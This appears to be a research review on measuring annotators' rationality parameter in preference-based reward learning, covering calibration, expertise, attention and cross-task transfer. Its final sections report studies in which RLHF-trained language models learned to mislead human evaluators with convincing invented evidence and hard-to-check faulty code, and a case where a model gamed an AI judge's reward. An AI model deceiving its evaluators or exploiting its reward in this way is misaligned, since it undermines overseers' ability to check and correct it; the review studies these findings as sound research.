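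Repeating questions is useful where annotators differ in taste. Two people who disagree with each other but never with themselves probably want different things, and an agreement-based method would wrongly treat one of them as unreliable. But repetition measures consistency, so someone who always picks the longer answer, even when it is worse, gets a perfect score. A person who remembers their earlier answer will also look more consistent than they are. Even with many repeats, we can estimate only the product of β and the reward gap between the options.

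Response times provide evidence separate from the choices themselves. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of that difference.

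That is 350 times as much as the choice, though still not a lot per question. Response times take almost no effort to record, so a project might as well keep them, but converting them into gaps is harder. The researchers could link the two because they already knew the gaps, whereas a project without known gaps would have to assume that link. A long pause over two chatbot answers might mean that they are about equally good, or that one of them contains an error that takes time to find. The experiment with bars can't show whether response times distinguish these cases, because nothing about the bars is hidden.

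### A known quantity inside the question

If the problem is that ordinary questions contain no quantity of known size, one remedy is to add one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with fixed thresholds. Besides comparisons, the system learns how likely an answer's value is to exceed a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds at 0 and 1, if the value exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its average is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

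The paper proves that two thresholds are enough to identify both numbers, and that comparisons alone are not. However, the distance between the thresholds is 1 only by definition, and the method gives wrong results if annotators differ in where they place "acceptable" and "excellent".

Money comes with a unit of its own. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, consider an electricity grid operator that pays households to change when they use power. A household's reward for an arrangement is the payment p minus a private cost c, so the noisy-rational rule becomes

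P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(p_A − p_B) − (c_A − c_B)]))

The cost difference is unknown, but the operator sets the payments. Since β is the coefficient on the payment difference, the operator can infer it by changing the payments and observing how the choices respond.

Suppose two households choose between doing the laundry at night (A) and turning the heating down for an hour (B). With equal payments, each chooses A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The operator then adds €2 to the payment for B. The first household now picks A 50% of the time. Its log-odds fell by 1 for €2, so its β is 0.5 per euro, and B costs it €2 more than A. The second household now picks A 27% of the time. Its log-odds fell by 2, so its β is 1 per euro, and B costs it €1 more than A. An operator who assumed a β of 1 for both would have estimated a cost difference of €1 in both homes, and might have turned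 down the wrong household's heating.

Landolt and colleagues assume in the main part of their paper that β is known and set it to 1, but in an appendix they drop this assumption and follow the steps above. The operator learns each household's costs multiplied by β, estimates β from questions with unequal payments, and divides by that estimate to recover the costs. The guaranteed bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/β, so a household with half the β needs roughly four times as many questions for the same accuracy. These are mathematical guarantees, and no real households took part.

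The appendix simplifies the proof by having the operator offer the same arrangement at two different payments. This cancels the cost but turns the question into known-reward calibration. Nearly everyone would rather do the same laundry for €5 than for €3, and their rare mistakes are little evidence of how reliably they weigh laundry against heating. The version with two different arrangements is better in this respect because the person has to make that comparison.

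Both versions depend on the choice rule being right. An annotator of the kind Christiano and colleagues assumed follows the rule with a β of 1 but answers 10% of questions at random. If the operator offers this annotator the same arrangement at two payments €2 apart, the annotator's choices imply a β of 0.84. If the payments are €10 apart, the choices imply a β of 0.29, because the random answers cap the annotator's accuracy. An ordinary calibration phase that uses points has the same problem. In either case, testing differences of several sizes would at least reveal it.

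### When money is a fair yardstick

The calculation assumes that each extra euro is worth the same, which is plausible for a few euros and less so for a few thousand. It also assumes that a euro matters equally to every household. If it matters twice as much to a poor household as to an equally rational rich one, the poor household's choices respond twice as strongly to payments, and it will look twice as rational. The grid operator can still get correct costs in euros by dividing by the coefficient on money, even though the coefficient no longer measures reliability alone. But a system that used the coefficient to decide whose judgement to trust would wrongly favour the poor household.

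Calibration also requires that the person choosing live with the result. A household paid to turn its heating down feels the cold and keeps the money, so it has a reason to weigh one against the other. An annotator who judges which of two condolence letters is kinder will receive neither. If the researcher pays a dollar more for choosing letter B, the annotator may take the dollar, which gives no information about the letters, or ignore it out of honesty, in which case the estimated β is zero however carefully they read. Attaching money to one letter and asking people which they would rather receive might avoid the problem. But this measures how much each letter is worth to them, and they may not value the kinder one more.

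## The case that no single rationality level exists

Calibrators and their critics in the previous section both assume that a person has a single β, and they disagree about how to find it. Some researchers doubt this assumption. Suppose a retired nurse judges chatbot answers about medicine and tax, and the reward gap is 1 in every question. She picks the better answer 95% of the time on medicine and 60% of the time on tax, so her β is 2.9 for medicine and 0.4 for tax. A calibration test with equal numbers of both would find her right 77.5% of the time, which implies a β of 1.2. That is too low for medicine and too high for tax, and a longer test with the same mix would make the estimate more precise without correcting either error.

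Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that the way people give feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. It depends on traits such as conscientiousness and on what the person already knows. For example, a novice who can't demonstrate a task well may still judge it competently. It also depends on the setting, since a doctor is likely to check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. And it changes as people learn, tire or lose interest.

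These points don't count equally against calibration. Differences between people are a reason to calibrate each person separately, and researchers can handle change over time by recalibrating. The serious objection is that β depends on context, so it can differ for one person within a single afternoon. Lindner and El-Assady offer a position and 18 research questions but no experiments, so the case has to rest on more specific models.

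### Expertise and difficulty

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) replace the number β with a function β(A, B), so that a person's reliability depends on which pair they are comparing. They do this partly because an earlier project trained some evaluators on summaries of Reddit posts and others on summaries of CNN articles, which produced specialists.

In their experiments, four simulated teachers compare clips of a simulated body learning to walk. Each teacher has a speciality, and the teacher's β falls along a bell curve as a pair of clips gets further from that speciality. A pair that mixes clips from two specialities may have no good judge. When the system picked a teacher at random for each pair, the walker ended with an average score of 259. Picking the teacher with the highest β for each pair raised the score to 890, and also favouring pairs of similar clips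 raised it to 950. In a second task, balancing a pole, choosing the best teacher raised the score from 396 to 756, but that gain is much less certain because there were only five runs per method and the standard deviations were more than 330.

The walking result shows how much a system could lose by ignoring expertise, if real expertise resembles the β functions that Daniels-Koch and Freedman set by hand. They gave the system access to these functions, which they concede isn't feasible with real people. They also acknowledge that their first attempts suggest estimating expertise will be hard.

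A calibrator could respond by testing each topic separately. That would work for the nurse, who needs only two tests. But with ten topics and 20 questions on each, a person has to answer 200 questions, and somebody has to decide in advance where one topic ends and the next begins.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the rationality level β vary from moment to moment within a task. A driver might have a high β on an empty road and a low one at a busy junction. The model multiplies β by the cost at each point on a route and adds up the results. The probability of the route falls exponentially with this total. At each point, β and the cost are both weighted sums of the same features.

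Under this formula, a driver who hates rain can make the same choices as one who concentrates in it, because choices depend only on the product of cost and β. Suppose a driver's cost is 1 per unit of traffic and 3 per unit of rain, and their β is 3 per unit of traffic and 1 per unit of rain. At a place with 1 unit of traffic and 2 of rain, the cost is 7 and β is 5, so the product is 35. Swapping the two sets of weights makes the cost 5 and β 7, which leaves the product at 35. The swap leaves the product unchanged everywhere else too.

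Lerner addresses this by observing several people who share the same costs and attributing what they have in common to the reward and their differences to β. This helps only if they find different places difficult. If some drivers are more careful than others but the same junctions confuse them all, the weights can be swapped as before. Lerner recovered the weights of a simulated agent in a small grid world but reports that the planned experiments, including those on human data, did not produce results.

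### The price of attention

Economists have a theory of why reliability would vary in the first place. In Matějka and McKay (2015), *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a person can study the options before choosing, but studying is costly, so they do only as much of it as seems worthwhile. The choices that result follow a modified version of the noisy-rational rule. For two options, it is

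log-odds of A over B = Δ/λ + ln(p_A / p_B)

where λ is the cost of a unit of information, and p_A and p_B are how often the person picks each option across all questions of that kind. 1/λ plays the part of β. The extra term reflects what the person expected before looking. If the options seem equivalent beforehand, the term vanishes and the ordinary rule comes back, as McKay and Matějka (2011) showed in an earlier version of the work.

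Suppose an annotator has noticed that the longer of two answers is better 80% of the time. Let the cost of attention, λ, be 1 and the reward gap be 2, whichever answer is better. The best policy is then to pick the longer answer 89% of the time. The annotator is right in 98% of cases where the longer answer is better and in 47% of cases where the shorter one is. Overall they are right 88% of the time, which gives a rationality level, β, of 1. With the same cost of attention and the same policy, a test made up only of cases where the longer answer is better would give a β of 2.1, and one made up only of cases where the shorter answer is better would give a β slightly below zero.

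The stakes also affect whether the annotator reads closely. If the longer answer were better 90% of the time, close reading wouldn't be worth the effort for a gap of 2, so the annotator would always pick the longer answer and get every exception wrong. If the gap were 4, they would read closely and catch 84% of the exceptions. No value of β in the ordinary rule can produce an annotator who gets every exception wrong, because the rule never puts accuracy below 50%.

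*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) similarly treats β as a measure of the resources a person has for working out which option is better. With no resources, a person does whatever they were already inclined to do, rather than choosing at random. This seems a better description of a bored annotator.

Rational inattention complicates both positions, though. It explains why a fitted β would vary, but it does so using a constant, λ, that a researcher might hope to measure. The researcher could estimate λ with calibration questions where the better option is equally likely to be on either side. To predict someone's choices on the target task, the researcher would also need to know what the person expects to see there.

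People can also attend to some features of an option and overlook others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own β on each question. For example, a robot might be able to carry a mug of coffee along either of two paths. Path A is better by 2 points because it stays further from a person, and worse by 3 points because it passes closer to a laptop. Someone who attends to both features with a β of 1 picks A 27% of the time. If they forget about the laptop, its β is 0, and they pick A 88% of the time.

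In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues sometimes told participants which feature to concentrate on when comparing paths. With this instruction, the robot learned a more accurate reward (p < 0.001) and participants found the questions easier. This suggests that an on-screen instruction can change what someone's answers mean. It doesn't show how much anyone's β changed, because the robot also changed how it interpreted the answers and which questions it asked. Not everyone liked the instruction, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

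### Habits

The evidence so far that β varies comes mostly from theory and simulation. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the ordinary noisy-rational model on real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal of the game is clear, so the reward is known. In all three kitchens tested, the model predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing.

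The model fails because it treats repeated choices as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the shortest. The commuter takes route A four days in a row, so their behaviour is predictable even though it is suboptimal. If the reward is known, the model still predicts B on the fifth day. Refitting β doesn't fix this, since no β above zero makes a worse route likelier than the best one.

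The alternative model assumes that people choose a policy, or a whole way of behaving, with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. After observing part of a person's game, the model infers which policies fit their behavior and predicts that they will keep following them. It did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people's games, with less than three minutes of play from each person to adapt to.

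Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward when the reward is unknown. They tested prediction and left reward learning for later, so this conclusion goes somewhat further than their experiment. Habit can also affect behaviour much more in a game with a long series of small moves than in a single comparison. And their own model includes a β. The result therefore counts mainly against the assumption that a person's errors are independent, and only indirectly against the idea that people differ in how closely they follow a reward.

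*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) takes a middle position by treating noisy-rational choice as one kind of irrationality among several. Short-sightedness and optimism each have their own parameter, which sets how strong the bias is. On this view, β might be a real property of a person but only a small part of what a researcher needs to know.

### A β for each answer

Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, attach β to the individual answer. They explain why with a famous puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone with statistical training may avoid the mistake, and their answer is valuable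 because the question misleads most people. A β that depended only on the question would discount this good answer along with the bad ones.

Their method asks a language model to judge how likely it is that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, the choice gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. With settings like these, β works almost like a switch that keeps an answer or throws it away.

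Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, after they removed stereotyping. They reduced every question to one unbiased and one biased answer. They used no annotators, and instead simulated four labels for each training question, three marking the biased answer as better and one marking the unbiased answer as better. They then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a chatbot, and measured how often the chatbot gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

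| Dataset | Test questions | Before training | Trained with fixed β | Trained with a β for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias | 2,900 | 42.4% | about 1.8% | 67.6% |
| BRU | 21 | 40.9% | 9–10% | 49.2% |

Setting the fixed β to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 made no real difference, because when every label has the same β, three biased labels outweigh one unbiased label whatever that β is. If the biased labels each have a β of 0.05 and the unbiased one has 0.95, the unbiased label outweighs the other three, with an initial pull on the reward model of 0.95 against their combined pull of about 0.15. On CogBias, the method still reached 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones by five to one.

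The CogBias result is impressive given how bad the labels were. The BRU result is weaker than it looks in the table, because guessing between two possible answers would get about 50%, and the improvement over the untrained chatbot was not statistically significant with only 21 questions.

Horter and colleagues also compared versions of the formula on BRU. A β based only on the answer got 54.6%, while a β based only on the question got 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. They take this as a sign that a β based only on the question may be weak. But it was bound to fail in this experiment, because all four labels on a question would get the same β and the biased majority would win again. The comparison shows that a β for each question can't correct a mistake that most people make on that question. It provides little evidence about the nurse, whose answers on medicine deserve more weight than her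 answers on tax.

Most of the improvement in these experiments comes from the judge. On CogBias, the chatbot improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge could identify with over 85% accuracy, and by no more than 1 point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. On BRU, the judge correctly identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. With a judge that accurate, developers could train on its judgments and ignore the annotators. The study compares the method with fixed and random values of β but not with training on the judge alone, so it's hard to say how much the human labels would add.

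On CogBias, the method also needed calibration, though of the judge instead of the annotators. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by finding the values that best separated unbiased from biased preferences on a validation set, which requires knowing which preferences are biased. They also used 20 annotated examples of each bias, 580 in all, to find the biases for which the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its scores. For BRU, they set θ without known answers, at the median of the judge's scores. Calibrating the judge might still take less work than calibrating the annotators, because 580 examples are enough however many annotators there are. But it relies on known right answers, just as gold questions do.

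Correct answers are hardest to establish when a choice depends on taste. Suppose someone keeps going to an evening class they dislike because they have already paid for it. A judge could call this the sunk cost fallacy, and the person could reply that they like to finish what they start. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it overrules what people say they want, but respond that they only reinterpret choices where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defence is fair for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but weaker for the evening class, where the right choice depends on what the person values.

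### A useful number need not be a trait

A defender of calibration can accept nearly all of this and still treat a rationality level as an average. A golfer's handicap, for example, predicts scores well enough to be useful, even though it doesn't describe every stroke and would be different in a gale. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that the noisy-rational model has been useful in practice despite its critics, and Lindner and El-Assady themselves admit that simple models of people make learning more tractable.

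The short-sighted simulated people in the study by Ghosal and colleagues support this reply. The fitted β that helped there differed from their true β of 1, but it brought the model's predictions closer to what they did.

Still, an average β is only safe to use for work that resembles the test. If the nurse's job stays half medicine and half tax, with gaps of 1, a β of 1.2 correctly predicts that she will be right 77.5% of the time. In a week of only tax work, she will be right 60% of the time. The gaps must also match those in the test. With the same mix but gaps of 3, the single β predicts errors in about 2% of cases, but she will make errors in almost no medical cases and 23% of tax cases, or about 11% overall. A β fitted on close calls will therefore be too high for easy ones, and an overestimate is usually more harmful than an underestimate.

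A single β may still be good enough for weighting the nurse against another annotator with the same mixture of work, but it is useless for deciding which of them should get the next tax question.

The more flexible models can't be fitted from choices alone. Daniels-Koch and Freedman supplied β by hand, Lerner needs people who share a reward but differ in what they find difficult, Merker and colleagues set β according to their instructions, and Horter and colleagues took it from a judge. None of them measured how much β varies within a real person. Until somebody does, a single fitted β is a reasonable starting point, but there is little reason to believe it describes anything stable.

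### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to ask the same people known-reward questions on several topics and at several stakes, then fit two models to their answers, one with a single β per person and one with a separate β for each condition. The better model would be the one that more accurately predicts answers not used in the fitting, since the model with more parameters will always fit the original answers at least as well.

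This would take a lot of answers. When the gap is 1, doubling β from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 73% to 88%. With 20 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. With 100 answers, the standard error falls to between 5 and 6 points, which is small enough to detect a doubling of β most of the time. Four conditions would require 400 answers from each person.

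The experiment should also vary what people expect, for instance by making the longer answer better half the time in one block and 90% of the time in another. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo et al., 2020) proves that, for any fixed prior beliefs, rational inattention can produce the same choices as any model in a broad family where people perceive each option's value with random noise. That family includes the noisy-rational rule, so a study that never changes people's expectations can't show whether their errors come from noise or from economising on attention.

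How β varied would also matter. One of Lindner and El-Assady's research questions is whether contextual factors can be modelled independently of personality. Suppose that moving from medicine to tax halves everyone's β. One annotator might go from 2 to 1 and another from 1 to 0.5. Neither has a single β, but the first annotator's β is twice the second's on both topics, so calibration on either topic would show whom to trust more. If instead the nurse is better on medicine and an accountant is better on tax, no single number per person can show whom to trust more on each topic.

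A β that depends on the answer is easier to test. Researchers could put the BRU questions to real annotators and check whether the judge's scores predict which answers are wrong, beyond what each annotator's overall accuracy predicts. They could then train one model on the annotators' labels with a β for each answer, and another on the judge's verdicts alone. If the second model did just as well, the method would be a way to replace annotators, and we would learn little from it about their rationality.

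## Tasks with no known-reward counterpart

To find out whether a person has a single β, a researcher needs known-reward questions on every topic of interest. For some annotation tasks, no such questions exist, or none resemble the task closely enough. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

For some tasks, nobody can state the reward. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether to give up a medical degree and train as a potter, and an annotator has to pick the reply that will serve the student better over the next forty years. Researchers can't score the replies, and waiting forty years wouldn't help much, since it would only show how life went in the career the student chose.

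In other cases a researcher can state a reward, but following it takes different mental work from consulting one's own values. Someone choosing a flat with a table that gives 3 points for a balcony and subtracts 1 for every ten minutes of commuting only has to add up the points. To choose a flat they will actually live in, they have to imagine living there, which the table wouldn't require even if it matched their tastes exactly.

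In other tasks, researchers know the answers only to the easy questions. Suppose annotators compare summaries of long contracts. Researchers can plant a wrong date in one summary and be sure that the other is better. But they can't be sure which of two accurate summaries is better when each leaves out different clauses, and they most need human judgments on pairs like these.

### When nobody can state the reward

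Researchers who study decisions use a person's own ratings as a partial substitute for known rewards. They ask the person to rate each item separately, then offer the items in pairs and count how often the person picks the one they rated higher.

Errors in the ratings then look like errors in the choices. Suppose two replies differ by 1 point in the annotator's considered opinion, and each rating misses that opinion by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The ratings will put the replies in the wrong order 24% of the time, so an annotator who always chose the reply they thought better would appear to make a mistake that often.

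This may be tolerable for questions of taste, where the system is trying to learn the person's considered opinion, but it is much less useful for the student's question. An annotator who wrongly believes that prestigious careers make people happy will rate and choose accordingly, and so will score very highly for consistency.

### Following a score and consulting one's own values

Economists have long given people rewards to pursue. Smith (1976) set out the theory of induced value in *Experimental economics*. Roughly, if an experimenter gives a participant a token and promises to buy it back for $7, the token is worth $7 to them as long as they prefer more money to less, whatever their tastes. Known-reward calibration relies on the same idea.

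Smith wanted to test theories of how economies work, and keeping people's private tastes out of the experiment helps with that. Gneezy's *Experimental methods* lists induced value among the principles that have defined experimental economics, along with abstract instructions, which presumably serve the same end. This is a sensible way to study a market, but it is less suitable for calibrating someone whose real task is to consult their tastes.

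Murphy, Stevens and Yadav (2010), in *A Comparison of Induced Value and Home-Grown Value Experiments*, tested whether the difference between induced and home-grown values matters for hypothetical bias, the tendency to name a different, usually higher, price when no money will change hands. Home-grown values are the ones people bring with them, such as what a particular mug is worth to them. When participants said what they would pay for a good with an induced value, Murphy and colleagues found no sign of the bias. They hypothesize that it arises when people form a value, not when they report it. Other experiments have found the bias more often with home-grown values, though few compare the two kinds of value cleanly.

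If that hypothesis is right, a test with tokens leaves out a step where people make errors. Suppose the noise in someone's choices has a variance of 1 when they can read an item's value off a card. If working out what a mug is worth to them adds independent noise with a variance of 3, the total variance is 4, so the standard deviation doubles and β is roughly half its value with tokens. A researcher who calibrated on tokens would overestimate β for mugs by a factor of about two.

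Calibration on tasks with known rewards can also make people look less reliable than they are. In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, often including price. *Are choice experiments reliable?* (2014) ran one with induced values, so that the researchers knew which option paid the most, and found that participants failed to choose it reliably. It found little evidence that monetary incentives or making the choices more salient helped. Combining several stated values seems to be hard in itself. Someone who adds up the points for two flats wrongly may still know at once which one they want to live in.

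### Whether β carries over from one task to another

Ghosal and colleagues examined the mildest kind of transfer from a calibration task that looks suitable. The grid and controls stay the same, and only the points for each colour differ. For each simulated person with a bias, they calculated the β that unlimited demonstrations would give under each of 1,000 rewards, and looked at how much β varied.

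For short-sighted people, β was steady across rewards however strong the bias. The variation among optimists probably comes from how the researchers modelled optimism. Their optimist exaggerates the chance of an outcome by an amount that depends on how good the outcome is. Suppose a move goes as planned 90% of the time and slips the other 10%, and the slip would lead somewhere 3 points better. At an optimism setting of 1, the person believes the slip has a 69% chance. If it would lead somewhere only 0.3 points better, they believe it has a 13% chance. The same optimist therefore plans quite differently depending on how many points are at stake. A short-sighted person applies the same discount regardless of the points.

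A steady β did not guarantee that the system would recover the reward. β was steady even in the cases of extreme short-sightedness described earlier, where too many rewards explained the behaviour equally well, and in similar cases of extreme bias. For example, someone who always moves at random has a β of zero on every task, but nothing can be learned from their choices about what they want. Agreement between several calibration tasks is therefore good evidence that β transfers, but not that the reward can be learned.

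Transfer can also fail between kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues point out that false beliefs about where a move will lead affect a person planning a path, but not one comparing two finished paths. If someone holds such beliefs, a β estimated from their demonstrations predicts their comparisons poorly, even on the same grid.

Simulated people can show how transfer might fail, but not how often it fails with real people. When Schrum and colleagues tried their method on simulated drivers, it improved labels by 61% on the calibration tasks and 55% on new ones. But they gave each simulated driver a fixed style, so the experiment tested the network and not the assumption that people behave predictably across tasks.

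Real people provided a harder test for Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 participants aged 8 to 30 three learning games in one session:

- In the butterfly game, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct choice earned a reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time.
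- In the box game, they looked for gold coins in two boxes. Only one box could contain a coin at any time, and the good box changed without warning.
- In the button game, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

The researchers fitted a learning model to each person's play in each game. The model's learning rate describes how far a single outcome shifts the person's estimate of an option's value. Choice noise is 1/β, where β governs how closely choices follow those estimates. The average fitted values differed greatly from game to game.

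| Average | Butterflies | Boxes | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | not on the same scale |
| Learning rate after good outcomes | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after bad outcomes | fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

A noise of 0.095 corresponds to a β of about 10.5, and a noise of 0.33 to a β of about 3. If the estimated values of two options differ by 0.5, the β from the butterfly game predicts that a person will pick the worse one 0.5% of the time, and the β from the box game predicts 18%. Eckstein and colleagues found that these parameters varied more between games than between people playing the same game.

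People's relative positions carried over somewhat better. After allowing for age, someone whose choices were one standard deviation noisier than average with butterflies tended to be about 0.28 standard deviations noisier with boxes and 0.19 noisier with buttons. There was no detectable relationship between boxes and buttons. Learning rates after good outcomes showed a similar but weaker pattern. Learning rates after bad outcomes may have been negatively related between the box and button games (p = 0.058), perhaps because a bad outcome always meant a mistake in the button game but often meant nothing in the box game.

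Correlations can be weak just because the parameters are hard to estimate. To check this, the researchers simulated players whose parameters stayed the same across all three games and fitted the models to them in the same way. For choice noise, the correlations were clearly weaker in real people than in simulated players for two of the three pairs of games. This was not the case for butterflies and buttons, so imprecise estimates could explain the weak correlation between those two games.

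These data partly support the idea that careful people are careful in every task. The largest source of variation across all the measures, accounting for about a quarter of the total, was how engaged players were. Disengaged players missed more turns and made more mistakes, and their choices tended to be noisier in all three games.

*Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* also found partial transfer. Sensitivity to good outcomes in one game correlated at 0.47 with the same measure in another, but sensitivity to bad outcomes showed no significant correlation between games.

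It is hard to say how much of this applies to annotators. Some of what looks like noise in a learning game is sensible exploration, especially when the good box keeps moving. An annotator comparing two answers has nothing to explore, so β may vary less in annotation than it did here. But these were three short computer games played on the same day, and they resembled one another far more than adding up tile points resembles judging letters of condolence. The evidence modestly supports using calibration to decide which of two people is more reliable, but counts against using the numerical value of β from one task in another.

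### When only the easy answers are known

Easy questions need not mislead a calibrator if they are easy only because the reward gap between the options is wide, since the noisy-rational rule accounts for that gap. They are still hard to calibrate on because nearly everyone answers them correctly, and the few errors may be misclicks.

Suppose the planted mistakes in the contract summaries create a gap of 6, the subtle omissions create a gap of 1, and an annotator gets 99% of the planted mistakes right. Under the rule, their β is 0.77, and they should get about 68% of the omissions right. A second annotator might have a β of 2 but answer 2% of questions at random because they press keys too fast. They would also score 99% on the planted mistakes, but 87% on the omissions. A third might check every date but have no idea which clauses matter. They could also score 99% on the planted mistakes,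 then do no better than chance on the omissions. More questions about planted dates would not distinguish these three annotators.

Difficulty can also change after calibration, because the system that produces the answers changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to win approval.

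In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, using the model's argument for one of them. Several readers without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, which the researchers determined with a full set of tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, the researchers trained models against two different reward models, which are automatic predictors of human approval. One was trained to predict people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other was trained on general chatbot preferences.

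| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before training | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If a correct judgement is worth 1 more than an incorrect one, the programming evaluators' β fell from about 0.79 to 0.17. In the first reading test, accuracy fell from 57% to under 42%, which is too low for any β of zero or more to produce.

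The evaluators were still making an effort, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds compared with 540). Even so, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the test, did worse on the trained model's output. Its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote for them.

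A calibration phase before training would have missed the problem, even with the same people, kinds of question and screen, because training changes which mistakes people see. If a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and an evaluator catches nine of them 95% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time, the evaluator catches 87.5% of mistakes overall. If training rewards approval, the model will tend to keep making the tenth kind and stop making the others. Once only the tenth kind is left, the same evaluator, reading just as carefully, will catch only 20% of mistakes.

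### The dispute over the training result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that faults in the training setup produced much of this effect. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that, by the paper's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. A model can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

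When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model exploiting its reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the exploitation did not return. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

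The critique also appeared as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, with a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. The reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't justify presenting the setup as standard practice, as the original paper did. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

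The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training will produce misleading answers. The human data matter more for calibration, and the critique does not refute them. The same group of people judged one model's outputs noticeably less accurately than another's, so a β measured on the first model would have been wrong for the second. How often this happens in commercial training is still unclear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still describes the result of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier one.

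### What more varied calibration can fix

A calibrator can reply that β should be estimated on several different tasks. The spread of β across them gives some idea of how much it might differ on the target task, and the system can work with a range of values.

Suppose a person's β is 0.5, 0.8, 1.3 and 2 on four tasks that share a unit, and ignore any error in measuring these values. The typical value is about 1. If the target task belongs to the same family, and the logarithm of β follows a bell curve, there is an 80% chance that the target β lies between about 0.34 and 3. Sixteen tasks with the same spread would narrow this range to between 0.44 and 2.3. More tasks would hardly narrow it further, because most of the remaining range comes from real variation in the person's β between tasks.

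A range this wide makes the system more cautious. If two options have a gap of 3, a β of exactly 1 gives the person a 5% chance of picking the worse one, and that mistake shifts the odds against the truth by 20 to 1. If the system instead treats β values of 0.34 and 3 as equally likely, the chance of a mistake is 13%, and a mistake shifts the odds by only about 6.5 to 1. This seems a good safeguard for a system that would otherwise be overconfident.

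The reply works best when the questions with known answers are mostly easy, because a project can often make harder ones. In the reading task, for example, readers with plenty of time establish the answer, and the annotator has three minutes to find it. Evaluators got about 41% to 43% of these questions wrong even before the model's training, so the questions were not easy. It remains uncertain whether questions made hard by a time limit resemble questions that nobody can answer with any amount of time.

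A range based on earlier answers gives much less protection once a model has trained on people's approval, since accuracy can fall below anything seen in calibration. Known-answer questions then have to include the current model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In its experiment, a model learned from a language model's judgements of its work, and with long training its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. The judge was a machine, so the right share for human judges could be quite different.

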